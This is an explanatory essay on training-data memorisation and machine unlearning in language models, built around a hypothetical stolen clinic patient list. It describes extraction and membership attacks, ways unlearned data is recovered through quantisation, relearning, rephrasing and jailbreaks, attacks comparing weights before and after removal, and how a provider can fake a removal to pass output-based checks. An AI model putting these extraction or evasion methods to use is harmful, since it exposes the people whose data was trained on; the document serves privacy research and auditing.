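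Membership inference tests only whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar new text, and the attacker looks for that difference. Researchers score these tests by how often they rate a randomly chosen training example as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen new one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

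The clinic might learn that a model had trained on its records and still not know whether anyone could extract them. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a recent membership test on small models and got scores above 0.96 for several of them. When they used the same test to predict which planted secrets an attacker could extract, the score fell to 0.544. The exposure metric did better, at 0.689, but that is still too low to assure any one patient that their data is safe.

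### Repetition matters most

The more often a text appears in the training data, the more likely the model is to reproduce it. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in the field. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation also increases with model size and with how much of the preceding text the attacker supplies.

Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by planting 800 secrets, all email addresses or phone numbers, in the data used to fine-tune four models (train them further for a particular task). Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. Google's Gemma 2, with two billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), reproduced 47% of the secrets that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten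 times. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 reproduced 16% and 64%, respectively. A newer Gemma model reproduced almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared fifty times.

Those secrets differed between groups, so some groups might have been easier to memorise. The researchers checked this by training Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. It reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

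The best evidence on records that appear once in training data comes from real personal data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models trained on emails from Enron, the bankrupt American energy company. They collected 315,000 responses and counted an address or phone number only if it occurred in the training data.

| Appearances in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
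|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

Only a little of the data that appeared once was recoverable. The rates also rise much later than in Noor and colleagues' experiment, probably because of the difference in scale. Their planted examples made up about a tenth of the fine-tuning data, and the models were trained on all of it three times, while the Enron emails were a small part of a huge general collection. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of chats is closer to Noor and colleagues' experiment, and mixing chats into a provider's main training data is closer to the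 Enron case.

Larger models leaked more. In one family of models that differ only in size, the 160-million-parameter model produced 6 real addresses per run when prompted with a blank email header, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model produced 263. The largest model tested had only 6 billion parameters, so the study's results may understate the risk from today's leading models.

Attackers also have trouble telling real data from invented data. In one set of runs, a model produced an average of 939 different phone numbers per run, and only 15 of them were real. An attacker would have needed the Enron files to identify the real ones.

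### Ordinary use and defences

Someone asking an ordinary question is much less likely to receive another person's data than an attacker who already knows the start of a patient's letter. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and searched the models' entire training data for matches with their output. They counted outputs that consisted entirely of a passage of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) reproduced from a training document. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 met this definition, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was the opening of a real training document.

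Models often copied as much text when given no prompt, or a single common word, as they did under attack, but most of it was licences, computer code and templates that occur many times. These were base models, which continue a text, so a chatbot trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

Removing duplicates before training is an inexpensive way to reduce how much text a model memorises. Models trained on data with duplicates reproduced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained without them, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). But deduplication only works on repeated passages. If a patient's phone number appears in 30 different appointment notes, the notes are not duplicates, so all 30 copies of the number stay in the training data.

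A stronger defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise during training. When Noor and colleagues used it, they extracted none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. But the models got much worse at their tasks. Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 47%, compared with 81% when the researchers limited each example's influence without adding noise. Random guessing would score about 33%. Differential privacy also protects only data from the training in which a developer uses it. One of the four models, VaultGemma, had its original training with differential privacy but still reproduced 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in ordinary fine-tuning.

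### What one pasted file leaves behind

If the blackmailer pasted the clinic's list once, the model could probably reproduce almost none of it. If the list had one email address and one phone number for each of the 40,000 patients, the Enron rates for data seen once suggest the model could reproduce roughly 70 email addresses and 570 phone numbers. These figures are a rough guide at best. A provider's filter should remove many of these details before training, and Makhlouf and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of responses from seven models, plus the original data to check against. But leading models are far larger than any in these studies, and *FictionalQA* notes that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions.

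A phone number alone does less harm than one linked to a name and a diagnosis. To expose a patient, the model would have to reproduce the whole combination correctly. Long passages that occur once in the training data are harder to extract than short strings that recur, so a particular patient's diagnosis is among the data least likely to be recovered.

The model is most likely to keep text that the file repeats. In the clinic's records, that would be its letterhead, phone number and doctors' names, most of which are public anyway. Among patients, those with long histories are at greater risk because their details recur from visit to visit. A blackmailer who pastes the same list into twenty chats raises the risk for everyone on it, unless the provider removes duplicates. The model's answers add repetition too. If it ranks the ten patients most likely to pay, those patients appear in both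 the records and the ranking.

These experiments all used text, so they provide little evidence about a woman whose photograph a criminal uploaded to an image generator. Her picture might appear in the training data once, or dozens of times if the criminal kept asking for new versions.

The clinic's records could also reach a model without passing through the blackmailer's chat. If the clinic refuses to pay and the criminals publish the files, other people may repost them on ordinary websites, where companies collect training data. King and colleagues note that web-scraped training data can include personal information from earlier breaches. OpenAI says it doesn't collect data from the dark web or from behind paywalls, but that wouldn't rule out collecting a copy from a public forum. Twenty reposts would give a model far more chances to memorise a patient's details than one pasted prompt,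 and deleting the blackmailer's chat wouldn't remove the reposts.

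## Methods for removing data from a trained model

If a provider trains a model on the blackmailer's chat before the clinic reports the crime, deleting the chat and its training copy does not change the model's weights. Researchers call attempts to remove training data from a model "machine unlearning". The examples to be removed are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

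### What counts as removal

The standard test compares the provider's model after removal with a hypothetical model trained in the same way on everything except the clinic's records. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The test therefore compares the full range of models that each procedure could produce. Unlearning is exact if the removal procedure is as likely to produce any given model as retraining without those records would be.

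Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a widely used version, which Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. Both of these conditions must hold:

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

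Here $D$ is the training data, $S$ is the forget set and $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D\setminus S)$ is a model retrained without the forget set. $U$ is the removal procedure, which starts from the model trained on all of $D$. $R$ is any set of possible models, such as all those that correctly complete "Maria Holm's diagnosis is", where Maria Holm is one of the clinic's patients.

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose one retrained model in 1,000 would guess Holm's diagnosis by luck. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the removal procedure may produce such a model up to about 1.1 times in 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ is 3, it may do so up to about 20 times in 1,000, which is a much weaker guarantee. The number $\delta$ is added to this limit and allows the procedure to fail completely with some small probability. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning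 is exact.

The second condition stops the procedure from removing too much. The clinic's phone number is on its public website, so perhaps 90% of retrained models could give it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a tiny $\delta$, at least 81% of the unlearned models must also be able to give it. A procedure that erased even public information about the clinic would fail this condition, and an outsider might infer from the gap that somebody had asked for a removal.

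### Retraining in full or in part

The obvious exact method is to delete the records from the training data and train again from the beginning. For a large model this takes weeks of computing, so a provider can't repeat it for every victim. It could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but the patients' data would stay in the model until then. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that retraining also requires the provider to still have the original data. The provider would therefore have to keep everybody else's records to be able to remove one person's.

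Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed a cheaper exact method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It has to be in place before training starts:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each example in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing with each other.
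3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When a user asks a question, all the models answer and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last copy saved before that example's slice.

With 20 equal shards, removing one patient's record costs 5% of a full retraining. Dividing each shard into 50 slices reduces the average to about 3.4%, but the developer then has to store up to 1,000 saved copies. The difficulty is that the clinic has 40,000 records. If the developer scatters $K$ records at random over $S$ shards (here $S$ is a number of shards, not the forget set), the expected share of the training that it must repeat is roughly

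$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

| Records to remove, with 20 shards | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10, scattered | 40% |
| 60, scattered | 95% |
| 150, scattered | Over 99.9% |
| 40,000, scattered | 100% |
| 40,000, all in one shard | 5% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the saving disappears at about three requests per shard, or 60 in this example. The clinic's list is more than 600 times that size. The saving returns only if the developer kept the whole chat in one shard. It might not have done so, because a developer would normally cut a text this long into many training examples and shuffle them.

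If the blackmailer spread the list over several chats, the developer would have to group examples by account. That conflicts with removing the link to the account before training, but the developer could instead group them by a secret-key code made from the account number. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data that people are likely to want deleted. A provider could put all consumer chats into a few small shards and leave books and web pages in the others. But if someone had reposted the clinic's files on the web, those copies would be in the other shards.

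### Why large language models aren't trained this way

In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests on simple tasks, SISA made retraining between 2.5 and 4.6 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, it made retraining only 1.36 times faster when they removed 39 examples. The share of pictures for which the right label was among the five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the pictures.

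Language models would probably suffer in the same way, since they depend on very large amounts of data. The developer would also have to run all 20 models for every answer. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) rejects SISA for large language models because storing, retraining and running so many models is expensive, and because models trained on different shards combine less well. More shards mean less retraining for each removal but more models to train and maintain, and *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, treats this trade-off as the main reason for turning to approximate methods. If a full training run cost $100 million, removing Maria Holm's record would still cost 5% of that, or $5 million.

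A provider could avoid much of this by keeping users' chats out of the main training run. It would train a base model on other data, save it, and use chats only in the shorter fine-tuning stage. To remove the clinic's records exactly, it would go back to the saved base model and repeat only the fine-tuning without them. Bourtoule and colleagues tried something similar with images. When they started from a model already trained on ImageNet and used ten shards for a new task, the loss in accuracy by the same five-guess measure fell to less than one percentage point. The provider would still have to repeat the fine-tuning for every model it had fine-tuned on the chats.

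Developers have also built models with removable parts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a public model, froze it, and then trained a separate module on each of several other datasets. A routing component chooses which modules handle each piece of text, and the largest model had 37 billion parameters. Removing a module guarantees, without retraining, that its dataset no longer affects the answers. The guarantee covers only whole datasets, so a provider that trained one module on each month's chats would have to remove everyone's chats from that month to remove the clinic's. It could then retrain that module without the clinic's chats.

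In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules, using a single training run. They aimed to control dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of virology, rather than to protect personal data. Removal is only approximate, because some of what the model learns from the restricted data also changes the shared weights. Like FlexOlmo, the method requires the developer to decide in advance which data might have to be removed, and stolen records aren't labelled as stolen.

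### Changing the finished model

If the provider took none of these precautions, it can only adjust the weights of the model it has.

**Gradient ascent** reverses the direction of training. Normally, software adjusts the weights to make each training passage more probable. For the forget set, gradient ascent makes the passages less probable by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

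where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. For Holm, $x$ might be "Maria Holm's diagnosis is" and $y$ the diagnosis. In the experiments for *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), larger models forgot chosen passages this way with little or no loss of general ability. Removing passages in several rounds worked better than removing them all at once, which would matter with 40,000 patients.

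Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the method can always make an improbable passage more improbable, and it keeps changing the weights long after the model has forgotten the passage. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly falls to zero and it starts to write gibberish. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the retain set well, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

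Stopping at the right moment doesn't guarantee a match with the retrained model either. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives apart two models that saw the same data in a different order. With enough steps, at least one of them must end up different from the retrained model. Training data isn't stored in separate parts of the weights that the provider can remove, because everything the model learned after the clinic's records built on weights that those records had already changed.

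**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' attempt to prevent the collapse. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the removal and $\beta$ controls how soon the method eases off. The fraction is 1 at the start, and NPO then pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, once the passage is ten times less likely than before, NPO pushes about 18% as hard as gradient ascent would at that point. Once it is a hundred times less likely, the figure is 2%. The loss can't fall below zero, so the method slows down as it succeeds. On a test with biographies of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of the data, and NPO gave reasonable results at 50%.

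NPO still acts on particular wordings. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when one answer becomes less likely, others become more likely. According to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), both gradient ascent and NPO shift much of that probability to close paraphrases. If the provider suppresses "Maria Holm tested positive for HIV", the model may become more likely to write "Maria Holm is HIV-positive". That might be good enough for a copyright owner who objects to copied sentences, but it doesn't protect Holm's privacy.

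**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works inside the model. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which the later layers use to choose the next word. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. It scrambles the activations for the forget set and tries to leave the others alone:

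$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activation in that direction, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term makes the layer produce meaningless activations on the forget set. The second keeps its activations close to the original model's on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this second term.

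The protection covers only what is in the sample of ordinary text, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Words from the forget set can also trigger worse answers to harmless questions, as in research described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). Most words in the clinic's records are ordinary medical ones, so a doctor asking for help with a referral letter might get nonsense. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the scrambling is also fairly easy to undo, because standard RMU mostly moves the activations along their main directions, which later training readily restores.

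**Weight edits** change one fact at a time. Shankar and colleagues describe ROME, which traces a fact such as "Maria Holm's diagnosis is X" to the layer that seems to contribute most to it. It then makes the smallest change to that layer that produces a different answer:

$$W'=W+a\,b^{\top}$$

ROME edits a fact by changing one layer's table of weights, using one list of numbers that responds to the subject, here Holm, and another that sets the new answer. It works for single facts but gets worse as edits accumulate. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits.

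An edit changes a model's answer but may not remove what the model learned, and the same fact usually affects other weights too. The provider also has to list every fact it wants to change, which for the clinic would mean entering the stolen patient list again as instructions.

Warnecke and colleagues calculate the correction differently, by estimating how much particular training data changed the weights and reversing that change. They can do this for a single detail, such as a phone number, wherever it appears in the training data, which would suit a patient whose number occurs in 30 appointment notes. They can prove that the method works for some simple kinds of model, but not for neural networks, which include all the models discussed here.

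### What the provider needs before it starts

Every method for changing a finished model requires the provider to specify what the model should forget, and most require the text itself. If Anthropic removed the blackmailer's chat on day 50 and erased every copy, it would have nothing left to put in the forget set. The clinic could supply its records, but it would have to hand over all 40,000, whereas a sample of 100 would have been enough for a search. A sealed evidence copy would be a better source, if the rules for opening it allowed this use. The provider should therefore decide whether to change the model before it destroys the last copy of the data.

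The provider would also have to treat each affected model separately. Xu and colleagues warn that someone who can compare a model before and after the change may be able to work out what the provider removed. This comparison is easy if the provider keeps offering the old version alongside the corrected one.

### Unlearning and untraining

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to remove the effect of having trained on particular examples. The target is a model trained without those examples, as in the formal definition above. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The target is then a model that never trained on any example of that concept or behaviour, including examples nobody has found.

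Triantafillou and colleagues argue that confusing the two leads people to use the wrong method or the wrong test. In one experiment they cite, methods built for untraining removed corrupted data when researchers had found all of it, but failed badly when researchers had found only part. They add that the field's existing distinction between "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" doesn't make clear whether the terms refer to the method or to its result.

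Most victims need untraining, which is how the paper classifies privacy deletions. The clinic's patients want the model to be as it would have been if the blackmailer had never pasted in their records. They don't need it to forget what HIV is or how doctors write referral letters. However, the distinction has two awkward results for them.

If the model memorised nothing from the chat, it needs no untraining, because it already behaves like a model that never saw the records. A model memorises little from a list that appears once in its training data, so a provider could often honestly say that no untraining is needed. This is much less likely to be true for patients with long histories, or for the ten patients the model ranked as most likely to pay.

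Untraining also removes only the influence of the data in the forget set. If the provider finds 2,000 of the 40,000 records, it has no reason to expect the others to disappear. If someone reposted the files on 20 websites and the provider trained on those pages too, removing the chat might change nothing, because a model retrained without it would still have learned Holm's diagnosis from the reposts. The provider would have to put every copy into the forget set or aim for unlearning in the broader sense, which means removing the diagnosis wherever it came from. A woman whose photographs trained an image generator might also want the broader kind, so that the model couldn't produce her likeness at all.

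Triantafillou and colleagues question whether NPO's paraphrases are a failure, since NPO might be a method for untraining. I think they would still be a failure in Holm's case. If her diagnosis appeared only in the blackmailer's chat, a model retrained without the chat wouldn't give it in any wording, so a paraphrase that reveals it shows that the untraining has failed too.

### Blocking the answer

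The provider can leave the weights alone and stop the model from giving the answer. This is output blocking, and it can act at several points:

- A filter checks the user's question or the model's answer against a list of names, or passes it to a classifier, and replaces the answer if it finds a match.
- Hidden instructions tell the model not to discuss a person.
- A small store of corrections sits beside the model, and the software uses a correction whenever a question matches one.
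- A second model adjusts the probabilities of the next word as the main model writes. In one version described by Shankar and colleagues, the provider trains that model with the objectives reversed, so that it retains what the main model should forget.

The last of these is a poor way to protect the clinic, since the provider would have to train another model on the patients' records and keep running it. The others also need a record of what to block. A list of names is less sensitive than a list of diagnoses, but thieves would still have reason to steal a list of everyone who has asked an AI company to suppress their medical details.

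A name filter that blocks "Maria Holm" also blocks answers about a footballer called Maria Holm. If the provider blocks the name only when a diagnosis appears nearby, a user may get around the filter by asking in another language or requesting the answer with the letters spaced out. If the model refuses to answer only about Holm, a user can guess that she asked for removal. The provider can reduce that risk by giving the reply it would give about any unknown person.

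Roland and colleagues, writing about dangerous abilities, object that filters leave what the model learned intact and that people who try hard enough can get around them. A filter also protects only the services that use it. If the provider runs one in its chatbot but not in its API, or if someone steals the weights, the model can still produce whatever it memorised.

Blocking still has practical advantages that the other methods lack. The provider can block a name in minutes without damaging the rest of the model, and can unblock it if the block was a mistake. One filter can cover every model the company runs, and can also catch personal data that a chatbot finds through a web search, which changing the weights would not affect. For a list that the model saw once and barely memorised, a filter may prevent most of the remaining harm.

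These advantages probably explain why the removals providers offer the public look like blocking. OpenAI's request form offers to remove personal data from ChatGPT's responses, but not from its models. Anthropic only leaves deleted chats out of future training.

I know of no provider that has publicly said it changed a production model's weights because someone asked for their data to be removed, though a company could have done so quietly. Shankar and colleagues link unlearning to the tools for erasure requests that OpenAI introduced after Italy's data-protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023, but those tools don't show that OpenAI altered a model. Employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have helped write research on unlearning methods. This shows that the companies are interested in the methods, but it doesn't show that they use them on victims' data.

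The provider will probably retire the model containing the clinic's records when it releases a replacement. If it trains the new model from scratch and leaves the chat out of the training data, the result is close to exact removal without any of these techniques. This isn't true if the new model starts from the old one's weights, and removal may be incomplete if the new model trains on text that the old one wrote. The provider also decides when to replace the model, and it may keep the old weights.

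## Tests of unlearning, and whether removal can be proved

After changing a model to remove the clinic's records, the provider's staff can ask it for Maria Holm's diagnosis. If the model doesn't give it, the removal may have worked, or the diagnosis may still be in the weights and come out when someone words the question differently. Researchers test whether removed text is still there by trying to get the model to produce it.

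### The benchmarks

Most of these tests use two sets of data from 2024, TOFU and MUSE. *TRACE* (2026) describes TOFU as 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and MUSE's news section as drawn from real journalism. Because TOFU's authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the researchers' training. The researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, try to remove a small part (often 1% to 10%), and compare the result with a model that was never trained on that part. MUSE, which also has a section of books, tests whether the model can still reproduce removed passages or answer questions about them, and whether an outsider could tell that they had been in the training data.

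A good score on these benchmarks mostly means that the model fails to answer direct questions about the information it was meant to unlearn. Work published later in 2024 showed that this does little to guarantee the information has been removed.

### How removed text came back

Providers often store a model's weights less precisely, which is called quantisation, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. According to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), quantisation can bring back information that a model seemed to have unlearned.

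*QUAIL* (2026) gives the reason. A model stored with $N$ bits per weight can use only about $2^N$ different values, and the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights. Quantisation moves each weight to the nearest of these values. Suppose the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8 and unlearning changes one of them from 0.312 to 0.324. With 8 bits the values are 0.00625 apart, so the two numbers become 0.3125 and 0.325 and the change survives. With 4 bits the values are 0.1 apart, and both numbers become 0.3. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantised model is nearly the same as the one before the removal.

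Quantising a model can undo unlearning because unlearning methods make only small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. A provider could remove the clinic's records from the full model and then undo the removal by serving customers a quantised version. It therefore needs to test the version that customers use.

Newer methods hold up better. After 4-bit quantisation, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 5.8 out of 100 for reciting MUSE's removed news and 0.9 for its books. It scored 28.8 and 25.5 for answering questions about them, though a model that never saw the texts would also get some answers right. But the problem remains. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that, in tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 4-bit quantisation generally left more memorised text than 8-bit.

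Further training can also restore removed facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) gave an attacker some of the facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed. After the attacker fine-tuned the model on those facts, the model regained 88% of its original accuracy on other removed facts that could not be guessed from them. Since the attacker never supplied those other facts, they must still have been in the weights.

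Someone with a few hundred of the clinic's stolen records might try the same method to recover other patients' records. But this experiment used information that the models had learned in their original training, and a list pasted once leaves much less to recover. Deeb and Roger also warn that when a model learned the facts through later fine-tuning, removal may look more robust than it is. Researchers usually teach models about TOFU's fictional authors this way.

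Users of a hosted model can't retrain it, but they can reword a question. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods with questions about hazardous knowledge. One was RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations. Simply rephrasing a question, or putting a few worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the removed material more than tenfold. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an evaluation in which Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as the training that teaches chatbots to refuse, and that both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

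That was still a problem in 2026. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four fine-tuning methods with adversarial prompts and in several languages, and concluded that passing a test of plain questions does not show that a model will resist a determined user. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports progress against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Its method had a leakage rate of 11.6% under jailbreaks, compared with 16.5% and 19.8% for two rival methods.

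### Comparing the models before and after

Retraining from scratch without the clinic's records avoids these problems, but it creates another if somebody still has the old model. They can compare the two models, and any text that the old one gives a much higher probability than the new one does is probably text that the provider removed.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without a tenth of them. The attacker knew how each removed passage began and tried to reconstruct the rest. One test used 1,000 invented patient records with names, dates of birth and doctors' notes.

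The October 2026 study *TRACE* tested approximate unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. The attacker knew nothing about the removed text but had the model's weights from before and after unlearning. The attack software used the changes in the weights to infer which words the text contained, then searched for sentences that fitted those words.

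| Study | Removed text and model | Removal method | What the attacker had | Passages recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Invented patient records | Retraining | New model | 0% |
| | | | Old model | 14% |
| | | | Both models | 21% |
| Wu and colleagues | News, Llama 2 (7 billion) | Retraining | New model | 1.3% |
| | | | Old model | 38.4% |
| | | | Both models | 43.8% |
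| *TRACE* | News, TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | NPO | Output probabilities of both models | 55% |
| | | | Weights of both models | 76% |
| *TRACE* | News, Llama 2 (7 billion) | NPO | Weights of both models | 95% |

The retrained model alone revealed none of the patient records, so the retraining worked. Most of the leak came from the old model, and the new one added to it because the attacker could compare the two and see what had changed. Wu and colleagues tried to hide the difference by adding unrelated texts to the retraining, which helped only slightly. Adding random noise helped more, but only at levels that made the model much less useful.

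In *TRACE*, the attack on Llama 2 still worked 95% of the time after 4-bit quantisation. It recovered about 74% of passages when the researchers removed 128 at once instead of eight. Exact retraining was a much better defence, although the attack could still rebuild a small fraction of the text.

### How much of this applies to the clinic

These attacks would probably recover far less of the clinic's list. In the *TRACE* experiments, the researchers usually trained each model on the texts five times, in a collection of only a few thousand short texts. Cutting training from six rounds to four lowered the share recovered from TinyLlama's weights from 84% to 51%. A provider that mixed the blackmailer's chat into its main training data might train the model on it only once. But the larger models in the study were generally easier to attack, and a leading commercial model is far larger than any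 of them.

Access matters even more, because someone using a chatbot sees its answers but not its weights. Some APIs also return word probabilities, which are enough for the weaker version of the attack, but the attacker needs them from both models. The attacker could have the old model's probabilities if the provider kept selling access to it, or if they had saved its output for the right passages.

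The provider's own engineers and anyone who steals the weights are therefore best placed to compare the old and corrected versions of the model. If the developer published the weights, anyone may have kept the old version, and the developer can't withdraw it. For a hosted model, the provider can reduce the risk by retiring the old version when it releases the corrected one and restricting access to the copies it keeps.

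Rewording a question needs no special access, so it is the more realistic risk for most hosted models. It works only if the model memorised something.

### Why the clinic can't check for itself

Suppose the provider tells the clinic that it has removed the records. The clinic asks the chatbot about Holm, and the chatbot replies that it has no information about her. The clinic would get the same answer whether the model never trained on the chat, the model trained on it without memorising her diagnosis, the provider removed the diagnosis, or a filter is blocking it.

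A membership test wouldn't settle the matter either. To interpret the result, the clinic would need to know how well a model that had never seen its records would predict them, and only the provider could train such a model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, describe these tests as weak and confounded for language models.

The clinic could prepare by adding a few invented patients to its database, much as Dragos put fake secrets in its prompts. If a model later recited an invented patient's details, it must have trained on the stolen list or a copy of it. If the model didn't recite any, the clinic would learn very little. A dishonest provider can also game some checks that rely on planted data, according to research cited in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026).

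### Faking a removal

Zhou, Zhu and Liu showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) that a provider that had removed nothing could easily pass checks that look only at a model's answers. They tested this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. If the request covered a whole category, they changed only the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into an answer. If it covered individual pictures, their software recognised those pictures and returned the kind of answer the model gives for pictures it has never seen.

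Three output-based checks then measured accuracy, signs that a picture had been in the training data, and differences from the old model's answers. The fakes passed 97.0% of the time for categories and 97.7% for individual pictures. A chatbot provider could try something similar with a name filter.

Their alternative compares activations inside the old and new models. An auditor runs both models on the removed pictures and on similar pictures that the provider kept. If the removal was real, the activations should change more for the removed pictures. The test looks for four kinds of change and accepts the removal if it finds at least two. It correctly accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of whole categories and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual pictures, and it caught more than 99% of the fakes.

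The test was worse at detecting incomplete removal. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the requested data, it still accepted 84% of the category removals and 65% of the individual ones. They haven't yet tried it on models that write text, but if it performed similarly there, a provider could leave data from 10,000 of the clinic's 40,000 patients in the model and still have a good chance of passing.

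### Evidence from the provider

Tiwary and colleagues, also in November 2026, proposed that the provider should produce evidence of removal itself. It would calculate a score for each text:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. If $G$ is high for the removed texts and close to zero for the others, the provider can show that its change to the model affected the intended texts. When a removal method leaves too small a gap, further training pushes the average towards 6, where a removed token is typically about 400 times less likely than before.

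Such a large gap shows that the provider changed the model, but not that the new model behaves like a retrained one. If the old model had memorised nothing about Holm, retraining would leave $G$ close to zero for her record. To get a good score, the provider would have to train the model against her record even though there was nothing to remove.

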